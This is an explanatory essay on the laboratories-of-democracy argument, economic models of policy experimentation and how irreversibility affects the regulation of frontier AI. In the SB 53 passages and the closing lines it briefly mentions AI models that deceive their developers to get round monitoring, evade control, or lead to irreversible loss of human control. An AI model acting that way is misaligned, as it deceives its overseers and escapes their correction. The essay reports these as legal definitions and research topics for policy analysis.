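# Regulatory experimentation across jurisdictions when AI failures may be irreversible

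## What is the laboratories-of-democracy argument, and what does it assume?

The laboratories-of-democracy argument is that each state in a federation, or each country, should be free to try its own answer to a problem so that others can see the results, copy the rules that do well and avoid the ones that do badly. Scholars use the term policy experimentation for trying different rules in different places or periods and using the results to choose later ones. In the United States the argument goes back to a 1932 Supreme Court dissent in a case about the sale of ice, and people now use it in disputes over who should regulate artificial intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, invoked the states' role as laboratories of democracy when it described them as the first regulators of new technologies on which Congress has been slow to act. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety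 law* calls California the "test bed" for governing the most capable models.

### The ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma's legislature declared the making and selling of ice a public business. A newcomer needed a licence from the state's Corporation Commission, which could refuse one if the licensed plants in the area already met the public's needs. Existing firms got licences on application. Selling ice without a licence was a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $25 a day. The New State Ice Company held a licence in Oklahoma City and had invested $500,000 there. Ernest Liebmann bought land in the city and began building a plant without a licence, and the company sued to stop him.

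The lower courts sided with Liebmann, and so did the U.S. Supreme Court in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), by six votes to two according to EBSCO. Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that the ice business was an ordinary private trade, like baking or shoemaking, and that the licence rule tended to foster monopoly. He accepted that states may pass experimental laws, but wrote that they may not save an arbitrary restriction on a constitutional liberty by calling it an experiment.

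Louis Brandeis made the laboratories-of-democracy argument in his dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), reprinted by Teaching American History. Some people blamed the Depression partly on unbridled competition and wanted to require a permit before anyone added capacity to a crowded industry. "Whether that view is sound nobody knows," Brandeis wrote, and he allowed that the remedy might be worse than the disease. He took this ignorance as a reason to let states try. In the closing passage, he counted it among the advantages of federalism that one "courageous state" could volunteer to "serve as a laboratory" for new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

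It is unclear whether Brandeis meant those last words as a condition or as an assumption, a question the law professors Golden and Levinson (2024) raise in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law*. As a condition, they limit his argument to experiments that affect only the state that runs them. As an assumption about state policy in general, they are often false, because spillovers (effects of one jurisdiction's rule, or of its failure, on people elsewhere) are, in Golden and Levinson's view, more common than their absence. Golden and Levinson add that Brandeis asked for room to experiment for "the states and the nation" alike, and that he was arguing against overreaching judges. People who now quote him against federal legislation are stretching his argument. The Supreme Court never overruled the decision, but later rulings have in effect superseded it, as the Center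 for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* explains.

The phrase "without risk" was fair enough for ice. In a passage of the dissent quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Brandeis observed that ice plants served small local markets because ice from far away could not compete with ice made locally. Oklahomans would therefore have paid for any price increase caused by the state's licences.

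Oklahoma's licensing law was nearly seven years old when the Court ruled, and the two sides still disagreed about whether it had done any good. The company's lawyers credited it with a visible improvement in the trade. Liebmann's lawyers replied that the ice makers could have bought better machinery and improved their service without it. In the reported arguments, neither side tried to settle this by comparing Oklahoma's ice trade with that of a state without licences. Legislators in other states had begun copying the law before its results were clear. Arkansas had passed a similar act in 1929, and legislators had introduced bills in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas.

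### Five conditions

Spelled out, the argument is a sequence:

1. A government adopts a rule that nobody has tried.
2. The effects stay mostly within its borders.
3. People can see what the effects are.
4. Other governments compare those effects with their own experience.
5. They copy the rule if it did well, and the first government repeals it if it did badly.

The laboratories-of-democracy argument eventually leads towards uniformity. Golden and Levinson report the political scientist Alan Tarr's point that if the states really were laboratories, everyone would adopt the winning policy once the results were in. The argument therefore supports variety only until the best policy is known.

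Each step after the first can fail, and together these steps require five conditions. One is containment, which comes from Brandeis himself and means that the people who live under a rule should bear most of its effects. A state minimum wage comes close to meeting this condition. If a state sets the wage too high, the workers who lose hours and the shops that close are mostly in that state, though there are some effects across the border. The effects of legal marijuana are less contained. After Colorado allowed its sale, residents of adjoining states could drive in, buy some and take it home. Nebraska and Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court to hear a case against Colorado, but the Court declined.

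Observability means that a rule's effects appear soon enough and clearly enough to measure. Seat belt laws meet this condition easily. Crashes happen every day and the police record them, so a legislature that makes seat belts compulsory can learn within a few years whether fewer people die. Comparability means that other jurisdictions can tell whether the rule caused the result and whether it would do the same for them. Seat belt laws also do well here, because cars and bodies are much alike from one state to the next. Minimum wage laws are a harder case, because a minimum that eliminates no jobs in a rich city could eliminate many in a poor county.

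Recoverability means that the state as a whole keeps its options, even if some people suffer permanent harm. When a state puts off its seat-belt law, people die on the roads, but the state can still pass the law next year about as easily as this year. A failure is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it would take so much money or time that the earlier options are gone in practice.

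The last condition is that officials are willing to learn from the results and act on them, even when the results embarrass them. A legislature that raised the minimum wage as a matter of justice may keep it whatever the employment figures show, and one that opposes minimum wages on principle will not copy its neighbour's success. Inertia is also an obstacle. Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, points out that an experiment needs a testable hypothesis, data collection, analysis and ideally a repeat, whereas most laws have no expiry date and tend to stay on the books.

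Few policies fully meet all five conditions, but when a mistake would do little harm, a government can manage with poor data and some spillover across its borders.

### Frontier AI and preemption

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers have needed a measurable threshold, and several have based it on the amount of computing used in training, the process in which a developer adjusts a model by running it over huge quantities of data. California's law of September 2025, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it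 turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

The main duty in laws of this kind is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document stating which severe risks the developer tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it then does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found some version of this duty in every one. The severe risks are called catastrophic risks, and each law sets its own threshold for how much harm counts. SB 53 sets the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

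Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) lists policy experimentation first among the usual arguments against it, while supporters cite uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Floor preemption, as a Duke University (2022) guide calls it, sets a federal minimum and lets states be stricter, so some experimentation can continue. Broader preemption stops it altogether. A provision in the 2025 budget bill, quoted by Hung (2026), would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models or systems, but Congress dropped it. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years.

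All five conditions look doubtful for frontier models, and containment looks the most doubtful. Developers do not train a separate model for each state, so a state that changes how a developer trains its model changes the model for everyone. Frazier contrasts training runs, which can cost millions or even billions of dollars, with pig farming. When California set conditions on how pigs must be raised for their meat to be sold there, farmers elsewhere could in principle keep a separate herd for California, and the Supreme Court let the law stand. In an earlier essay, The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025), Frazier argued that laws affecting training may breach the constitutional bar on states regulating beyond their borders, though he conceded that the doctrine is unsettled. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*,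 made the political objection that the laboratories ideal breaks down when one or two large states set the rules for all. Even California's advisers wrote of "national ripple effects" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

This objection has limits. A duty to publish a safety framework need not change the model, and a developer can still withhold a finished product from one market. Many AI rules also have only local effects. Frazier's example is a school district's policy on when teachers may use AI, which affects only that district. If the effects of a strict rule cross borders, so does the harm from a lax one, though proponents of the objection do not emphasise this. Preemption would replace fifty state experiments with a single national one, and the rest of the world would still be exposed to the outcome.

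Lack of containment also undermines comparisons between states. If a California rule makes a developer more careful, Texans get the more careful model too, so comparing the two states' records doesn't show the rule's effect. Models also change so fast that a result from one generation may not hold for the next. California's legislators seem to have expected this, since SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions.

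As for observability, catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a rule works. Lesser incidents would be more informative, but much of that record will stay private. The text of SB 53 in AGORA exempts developers' incident reports from public-records requests and provides for an anonymised yearly public summary, starting in 2027. Developers must report incidents in which a model deceives its own developer to get round monitoring, but outsiders are unlikely to be able to count these themselves.

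It is harder to generalize about willingness to learn, except that people can easily mistake a bill's political success for evidence that it works. CSIS calls the states test beds because the strictest bills failed while moderate ones became law. Those outcomes are evidence about which bills can pass. Governor Newsom vetoed the best-known strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so nobody has seen how its rules would have worked.

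### A failed rule and a failed system

The remaining assumption is that failures are recoverable. Either the rule or the AI system it governs can fail. In Oklahoma this distinction hardly mattered, because a bad licensing law meant expensive ice and a few missing ice plants, which people could build once the law was gone. It matters a great deal for frontier AI. Legislators can repeal or tighten a statute within a session, but they cannot recall model weights that a thief has copied or that a developer has posted for anyone to download. Most AI failures can be remedied. For example, a company can withdraw a hiring tool that discriminates and compensate the people it turned away. The worry concerns a small class of failures at the frontier, and the size of that class is disputed.

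Frazier would object that a bad rule can also do lasting damage. Early regulation may entrench the large firms that can best afford to comply, and because inventions build on one another, slower progress now means slower progress later. Both effects are plausible, and they mean that repealing a rule may not undo all of its damage. Still, repealing an overly strict rule gives a government back the choice it had before, despite the lost time and money, while tightening a lax rule after a model's weights have been released does not.

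The two kinds of mistake also look different during the trial. The drawbacks of an overly strict rule tend to show early, as compliance costs and delayed products, and the affected companies have good reason to publicize them. An overly lax rule costs little and appears to work until the failure it should have prevented. Governments comparing results before then would have good reason, given the evidence available, to copy the lax rule.

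## Do separate governments in fact experiment and learn from one another?

Governments do copy one another. In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, the economist Strumpf (2002) repeats a story that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Whether copying usually involves learning is an empirical question. But before any copying can happen, the laboratories argument requires a government willing to try a rule first and bear the consequences if it fails.

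### Waiting for a neighbour to go first

Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, doubted that many governments would be the first to try a new policy, because politicians want to be re-elected. A governor who will probably win on her present record gains little from a new welfare programme that works, since it only widens her margin, but she may lose her job if it fails. She therefore has reason to turn the programme down even when it would probably do the state good. A governor who is well behind in the polls might gamble on it, so some bold policies may still be tried, though not necessarily the ones worth trying.

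Free-riding makes the shortage worse. The state that runs a trial pays for it, while other states can wait, copy what worked for free, and skip what didn't. Strumpf added political ambition to his own model and found that it can reduce experimentation too, depending on how the election works, although ambitious local politicians are often said to innovate to win higher office.

Strumpf's basic model has two regions and two periods, and in each period a region uses either a familiar policy with a known payoff or a new one with an uncertain payoff. Because the regions' payoffs are correlated, both can learn from a trial in the first period, but a local government counts only the benefit to its own region. The national government in the model counts the benefit to both, but it must give them the same policy. It experiments more than the separate regions only when the regions are sufficiently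 alike. Similarity makes a single national policy more likely to suit both regions, and it also makes a neighbour's trial a better substitute for a region's own.

This can change when there are several untried policies. A region that repeats its neighbour's trial may learn little more than it would by watching, whereas one that tries a different policy learns from both trials. Regions that want to use their neighbours' results then have a reason to run different experiments. Separate governments may therefore test more policies than a national government that can try only one at a time, which supports Brandeis's conclusion, though for a reason he did not give.

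Strumpf's variety may not survive when one untried policy looks clearly better than the rest. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, show that separate districts may then all choose the favourite, while a national government would spread its trials over several policies. They assume that a second trial of the same policy turns out like the first, so duplicate trials are wasted. When policies are equally likely to succeed, a district in their model prefers to try a different one from the other districts. That variety therefore probably depends on having several similarly promising policies to try.

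### What a national government would do

Strumpf assumes a uniform national policy partly because regions assigned the least attractive experiments would try to block them. Cai and Treisman think the assumption is wrong. Britain is among the most centralised democracies, but a 2003 survey counted well over 100 local pilot schemes there in the previous five years, including payments in 15 areas to keep teenagers in school. Even the Soviet Union under Brezhnev let Georgia try Hungarian-style farm management, which became the model for a national scheme in 1982.

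When a national government can vary its policies from place to place, how much it experiments depends on what its politicians want. Cai and Treisman's model has three districts of equal size and two periods. Suppose that a successful policy gains a district 1 per period, a failed one loses it 1, the chance of success is one in four, and voters care equally about both periods. A district that runs the trial expects to lose half a unit in the first period. If the policy works, the district keeps it, which adds a quarter on average in the second period. The district expects to lose a quarter overall, so it declines. If the policy suited the other two districts equally well, each could copy a success and would gain a quarter on average. The three districts together would therefore gain from a trial, but none of them will run one.

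In general, let *q* be the chance of success, *S* the gain from success and *F* the loss from failure. The experiment's risk is the expected loss divided by the expected gain, (1 − *q*)*F*/*qS*. A district acting alone will experiment only if this ratio is at most 1 + δ, where δ is the weight voters put on the second period. The three districts together benefit from at least one trial if the ratio is at most 1 + δ(1 + 2γ), where γ is the fraction of a success that a copying district enjoys. In the example, the ratio is 3 and the two limits are 2 and 4.

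A candidate for national office faces different incentives, because she needs to win only two of the three districts. She can promise to run the risky trial in the third, whose voters suffer if it fails, while her supporters copy it if it works. Her rival can do the same with a different district. No platform is sure to win, so in equilibrium both candidates randomise. Even if the chance of success falls to one in ten, so that the expected loss outweighs the expected gain for the three districts together, the candidates still promise one trial on average.

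Cai and Treisman conclude that centralisation tends to produce too much experimentation and decentralisation too little, though a national candidate may fail to propose a trial in a district that ought to run one. Adding districts widens the gap. Under decentralisation, when each district decides at random whether to experiment, the expected number of trials levels off as districts are added, whereas the number under a national government keeps growing.

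The finding of too much experimentation depends on a national majority being able to force a trial on a minority. Strumpf expects the minority to resist, and Cai and Treisman leave out legislatures, where the minority would have the best chance of resisting. Their basic model also leaves out trials that harm neighbours. When they add such harm, a national government may experiment less than separate ones, which leaves people better off because separate governments ignore the harm they do to their neighbours.

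### Choosing what to test

Counting trials leaves out whether the results are any use to anyone else. In Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, each district chooses what to test as well as whether to test it. Imagine two states planning a health reform, one of which wants more redistribution and the other a larger role for the market. The model has three steps:

1. Each state picks a version of the reform.
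2. Each decides whether to pay for an experiment that may improve its version.
3. Both see the results, and each then keeps its own version or adopts its neighbour's.

A successful experiment adds 1 to a version's value. A state also loses more the further the version it ends up with is from its ideal.

The best joint plan is for each state to test a version somewhat closer to the other's taste than it would like. Each gives up a little of what it prefers, but a success becomes easier for the other to adopt. If a state's loss rises with the square of a version's distance from its taste, each should move by *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap between their tastes, where *p* is the chance of success. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the probability that a given state succeeds while the other fails, which is when copying helps. It never exceeds a quarter, so the two versions should move closer together without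 becoming identical.

Left alone, the states may do the opposite. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-three chance of success and costs a quarter of what a success is worth. A state with no neighbour would experiment, since a third is more than a quarter. But if a neighbour is testing a version the state likes just as much as its own, the state's own experiment helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The probability of that is two-ninths, which is less than a quarter, so the state waits.

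The neighbour can anticipate this and choose a version that the other state would dislike copying. In this example, both states keep experimenting only if copying involves an extra loss of at least a quarter. If the loss is the square of the distance, tastes that are 0.5 apart are enough. If tastes are somewhat closer than that, each state tests a version more extreme than it wants, to keep the other from free-riding. Both would be better off testing the versions they prefer, but nothing holds them to such an agreement. When tastes are closer still, the distortion is not worthwhile, and one state experiments while the other waits. This is a problem for the laboratories argument, because similar states could learn most from each other.

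Callander and Harstad next add a national government that waits for the results and then imposes one version on both states. If only one experiment has succeeded, it chooses that version. Otherwise it chooses the version closer to the median voter's taste. Taken alone, imposing one version is wasteful, since a state may have to give up a good policy, but the states know about it in advance and so have reason to experiment and to converge. A state that doesn't experiment risks living under its neighbour's failed policy, and a state that moves towards the centre improves its chance of winning. In the example, a gap of 0.41 between the states' tastes is enough for them to test their preferred versions, and at wider gaps they start to converge. Harmonising is better than leaving them alone when the gap is between 0.24 and 0.35.

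With two states, however, harmonising can help only if an experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed. Otherwise a state runs too great a risk of succeeding and still losing its policy. The condition gets stricter with more states, and with fifty the chance of success would have to be below 2 percent. A payment of the right size from the state that copies to the state that innovates produces the best joint outcome, which harmonisation never can.

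The same model complicates the observability condition. States need to see each other's results to learn from them, but if a state can easily see and copy a neighbour's success, it is more tempted to wait for the neighbour to experiment. More transparency can therefore leave both states worse off.

These models conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because centralisation works differently in each. Strumpf's national government imposes one policy from the start, Cai and Treisman's can choose a separate policy for each district, and Callander and Harstad's picks one policy for all districts after they have experimented. This is why adding districts makes centralisation more useful in Cai and Treisman's model but less useful in Callander and Harstad's. In the first, national candidates get more places to experiment on. In the second, some district will almost certainly succeed even without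 the threat of harmonisation.

In all three models, a failure is also temporary or has a fixed cost. The political scientists Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter modeled a policy that is hard to reverse. Livermore's *The Perils of Experimentation* simplifies their model to two states. The policy costs nothing to try and is probably good, but might turn out badly. Each state would like the other to go first, and nobody decides which one does. Both may wait and lose the benefits in the meantime, or both may go ahead and discover a mistake too late. In Livermore's version, they capture the value of waiting at most half the time. Free-riding can therefore be a problem even when experiments cost nothing.

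### Who runs the trials, and what they learn

Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that the real laboratories are networks of interest groups, activists and funders, rather than the states themselves. States are short of resources, tempted to free-ride and run by officials with the wrong incentives. Tyler and Gerken think states still pass new policies because the networks do most of the work needed to produce them, give officials reasons to support them and enlist the federal government to change the conditions that states face. They want courts to set ground rules for competition between networks instead of trying to protect state autonomy.

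If they are right, the free-rider problem is less serious than the models imply. A national campaign group that pays for a trial in one state also benefits when ten others copy it, so it takes account of gains that a single governor would ignore. But such a group usually favours the policy before the trial starts, so it has reason to choose states where the bill is likely to pass and little reason to publicise a disappointing result. Networks could therefore produce many new laws without much learning about whether those laws work.

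Livermore's main concern is that campaigners learn how to campaign. He distinguishes deliberative information, which bears on whether a policy does any good, from political information, which bears on who supports it and how it affects political careers. When a town bans plastic bags, other towns can see whether less waste reaches the landfill. Politicians can see whether council members who opposed the ban lost their seats, and bag manufacturers can see which messages worked against it. Political information can benefit the public, for example by showing a party what voters want. But well-organised groups are better able to collect it and exploit it in the next town. Livermore therefore expects separate governments to produce too little useful information and too much harmful information, since they ignore how both affect everyone else.

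This argument depends on predicting who will make better use of the lessons, which is hard. Livermore imagines an official in the mid-1990s deciding whether federal law should displace local smoking bans. The tobacco industry had money and skilled lobbyists, so the official might have expected it to gain most from a series of local fights. But studies generally found little or no harm to bars and restaurants, the politicians who backed early bans faced no great backlash, and more places adopted them. Livermore accepts that such predictions are tentative. If his framework could have justified stopping the smoking bans, it is a weak basis for stopping other experiments unless there is strong evidence about the groups involved.

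### What counts as an experiment

Even a government willing to go first may not produce a result that others can interpret. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen add three requirements to the hypothesis, data and repetition that Frazier asks for: policies that differ in a way that tests the hypothesis, some control over other causes, and a written account. They accept rough versions of these, but argue that states often fall short. States differ in so many ways that comparing them is like running a laboratory with fifty animals, no two alike. They also change several things at once, or drop a policy before enough data are available. An official who has persuaded others that a programme will work has little to gain from a study showing that it didn't. States can also free-ride on one another's data collection.

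Wiseman and Owen's main example of a better approach is federal. In 1928 Hugh Hammond Bennett, a soil surveyor at the US Department of Agriculture, and a colleague estimated that the country was losing 1.5 billion tons of soil a year. The department set up research stations around the country to test crops and ploughing methods. From 1933 Bennett headed a new soil erosion agency, which signed five-year agreements with nearby farmers to carry out conservation measures. The work continues and has led to hundreds of scientific papers. In education, the Obama administration's Race to the Top programme made states compete for federal money to try school reforms. It resembles Rose-Ackerman's proposal that the national government counter free-riding by offering grants and prizes for new ideas.

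These cases show that a national government can run experiments, though Wiseman and Owen do not claim that it will always run them best. Soil conservation is an unusually favourable case. Researchers can treat one field and leave a similar one alone, which they can't easily do with a law that covers a whole state. The stations mostly tested methods that farmers could choose to adopt, and did not have to compare rival legal rules. Earlier federal policies had also helped cause the Dust Bowl by encouraging farmers to cultivate the dry lands of the Great Plains.

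## How does irreversibility change the value of trying a policy and learning from it?

A research station that tries a bad ploughing method loses a crop but can return to the old method the next spring. If the harm would outlast the trial, starting it may be a mistake, even when the odds and the stakes are the same. Economists studying wilderness worked out why in the 1970s.

A government that leaves a wild valley alone can still develop it later, but it can't turn a building site back into wilderness. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has an extra value, because a government that has already built can't use what it learns. Economists call this quasi-option value and trace it to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974). Even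 a government that cares only about average outcomes should count it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent, but not necessarily ban it. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three ingredients of quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If any one of them is missing, quasi-option value disappears.

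### A two-period example

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology. The technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 10 in each of two periods, and a 20 percent chance of being harmful and bringing a loss of 30 in each. Both periods count equally. Allowing the technology for a single period is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. One period of either use or research is enough to show whether the technology is safe.

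If the harm stops when the government withdraws the technology, allowing it immediately gives an expected payoff of 2 in the first period. In the second, the government keeps a safe technology and withdraws a harmful one, so the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, for a total of 10. Waiting for research gives 0 in the first period and 8 in the second. Allowing the technology now is better because the government learns as much from use as from research and also gains the expected 2 in the first period.

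Now suppose the harm continues after withdrawal. Allowing the technology at once still brings 2 in the first period. But the government can no longer use what it learns, because a harmful technology will cause another 30 in harm in the second period whether or not anyone still uses it. The second period is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and the total falls from 10 to 4. A government that waits for research can still refuse to allow the technology, so waiting is still worth 8, twice as much as allowing it at once.

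If the government waits but learns nothing, it faces the original gamble one period late, which is worth 2 rather than 8. The difference, 8 − 2 = 6, comes from learning and is called the quasi-option value. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole. That value is only 8 − 4 = 4 here, because a government with no prospect of research would release the technology at once, with an expected value of 4, rather than wait for 2.

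The figure of 6 also assumes that research identifies every harmful technology. If researchers recognise a harmful technology with probability *r* and never mistake a safe one for harmful, waiting is worth 2 + 6*r*. If they recognise only a third of harmful technologies, waiting is worth 4, which is no better than going ahead.

Whether harm persists matters more over a longer horizon. Over ten periods, immediately allowing a technology whose harm persists is worth 20, while waiting one period for research is worth 72. If the harm stops when the technology is withdrawn, allowing it immediately is worth 2 more than waiting, however many periods follow.

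According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, the preference for waiting holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it can fail when people are very reluctant to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

### When only use can teach

So far we have assumed that researchers can find the answer without anyone using the technology. If they can't, a government that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Waiting is then worth 2 and the quasi-option value is zero. Allowing the technology at once is worth 4, so the government should do that even though the harm would persist.

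The government might do better with a pilot at one-tenth scale. Suppose the pilot is as informative as a full release, but its gains and losses are one-tenth as large, so a safe technology yields 1 and a harmful one yields −3. The first period is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. In the second, the government extends a safe technology to everyone, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8. It does not extend a harmful one, but the pilot's harm persists, which subtracts 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The total is 0.2 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.6, nearly as much as the value of waiting for perfect research.

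That result depends on the harm being proportionate to the size of the pilot. A single release can cause some harms, such as when a pathogen escapes from a small laboratory, and some ecosystems collapse when a small extra disturbance pushes them past a threshold. If a pilot can trigger the full harm, its first period is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 30 = −5.2 and its second 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, for a total of −3.2. This is worse than a full release, because the government takes the whole risk for a tenth of the first period's gain. It is also worse than never allowing the technology, which is worth 0.

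Between these extremes, a pilot that loses *L* per period when the technology is harmful is worth 8.8 − 0.4*L*. It is better than a full release if *L* is below 12, which is 40 percent of the full harm.

In the laboratories argument, one state serves as a pilot for the others. Suppose ten equal states share the gains, and one allows the technology while the other nine watch. If the harm stays inside the first state, that state expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 over the two periods. Each of the others copies the technology in the second period if it proves safe, and so expects 0.8, which brings the expected total for all ten to 7.6. Every state would rather be one of the nine, which is the free-riding problem again. But if nobody goes first, each state expects only 0.2.

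Now suppose the one state's trial causes the full harm, spread evenly over all ten states. The state running the trial still expects to gain 0.4, because it bears a tenth of a harm that is ten times as large. Each of the other nine now expects to lose 0.4, so the total is −3.2, compared with 7.6 when the trial met Brandeis's condition of being "without risk to the rest of the country". The state that decides whether to run the trial expects the same payoff in both cases, so it has as much reason to run the disastrous trial as the useful one.

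### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt AI, largely because they disagree about how people learn its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn them as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely.

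A sector should switch once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the product of the chance that the disaster happens now, the chance that the sector is then stuck, and everything it would lose by being stuck. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and the others follow, slowly at first and then faster.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because a more powerful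 technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far ahead.

These decades are only an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The wait is long partly because learning is slow. With their numbers, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20 percent to about 8 percent. They also assume, as a simplification, that a year without a disaster is equally informative whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

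Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. In his two-period model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and the chance of discovering it equals the scale of use, so they have an even chance of discovering the harm if they use a harmful technology at half scale.

If the government can withdraw the technology, the chance to learn from its use is a reason to speed up. With the payoffs from the example, a government that couldn't learn should allow the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. A government that learns from use and can withdraw the technology should allow it up to a 40 percent chance of harm.

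When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use should make an optimistic government more cautious, and it can persuade a pessimistic one to try a technology it would otherwise refuse. At a 20 percent chance of harm, a government that could not learn from use would release the technology in full and expect a gain of 4. On Gans's assumption about learning, it should instead start at two-thirds scale, which is worth about 4.7. At a 26 percent chance of harm, a government that could not learn would refuse the technology, but one that could should start at a little under half scale, for an expected gain of about 1.4. The one-tenth pilot does badly even if its harm is proportionate to its scale. It misses nine harmful technologies in ten, so at a 20 percent chance of harm it is worth about 2.7, less than a full release. A small trial therefore has to reveal the harm as well as keep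 it small.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" and accepts that it works for products such as drugs. He doubts that it can reveal effects that appear only when many people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still alter how people behave once everyone uses it. If he is right, the case for waiting is stronger for harms that researchers can provoke in a laboratory than for harms that emerge from mass use.

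### The developer's optimism

The discussion so far has assumed that a well-meaning government runs every trial. In practice, a developer runs the trial, sees the results first and bears only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms in that position adopt a new technology too early and may introduce it to sectors in the wrong order, as when a platform profits from disinformation that damages democracy. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but can't correct the order. Barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date can correct it, and some version of that rule always improves on leaving firms alone.

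*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds the case of a developer that honestly believes its product is safer than the public thinks. A tax on actual damage fails in this case, because a developer that expects little damage also expects to pay little tax. A tax charged in advance would have to take the developer's beliefs into account, and the developer would pay less by pretending to be more worried than it is.

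They propose a two-stage rule. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator permits full release. Otherwise it requires a test on a limited number of users, then either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. In their model, this rule produces the best possible outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a voluntary test of this kind.

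The rule depends on the regulator being able to withdraw a product. When release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the testing stage disappears, and the regulator should permit products with a positive expected value and forbid the rest. But they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which also removes the later decision about whether to expand. If that decision is restored, testing can still be worthwhile. The pilot worth 7.6 does lasting harm if the technology is bad, but the 90 percent of people who don't yet have it avoid that harm.

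A regulator may not know what a developer will be able to learn. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes that research cannot be undone and looks for the rule that does best in the worst case. That rule charges a fixed fee to take part, adds no tax on research up to a limit, and prohibits research beyond it. Below the limit, the regulator can let the developer decide how to respond to bad news. The developer always wants to go further than the regulator does, so if bad news makes the developer want to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

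The hard stop guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each stage of development without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, enough for it to continue but not enough to justify the risk to everyone else. Without a limit, the public's worst-case losses can grow without bound. The stop also halts a developer with excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't distinguish it from a weakly optimistic one. A regulator that learns for itself can move the limit, but should do so only in response to its own beliefs, not just because the developer has become more confident.

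### Limits on the pace of AI

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a regulator learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up risks an irreversible mistake, while waiting postpones the benefits. No rule does better in the worst case than a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Other rules do equally well in the worst case, but this is the only one of them that the regulator would never have reason to rewrite later. This is useful because a developer that expects the regulator to give way can act on that expectation.

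Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because further scaling taught people a great deal without, in their judgment, causing significant harm. They do not conclude that governments should curb AI development now, and they leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

Waiting can also help because researchers make the technology safer in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator that doesn't know how productive that research will be. The regulator wants to promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI and a deadline that keeps the leading developer from falling behind a rival.

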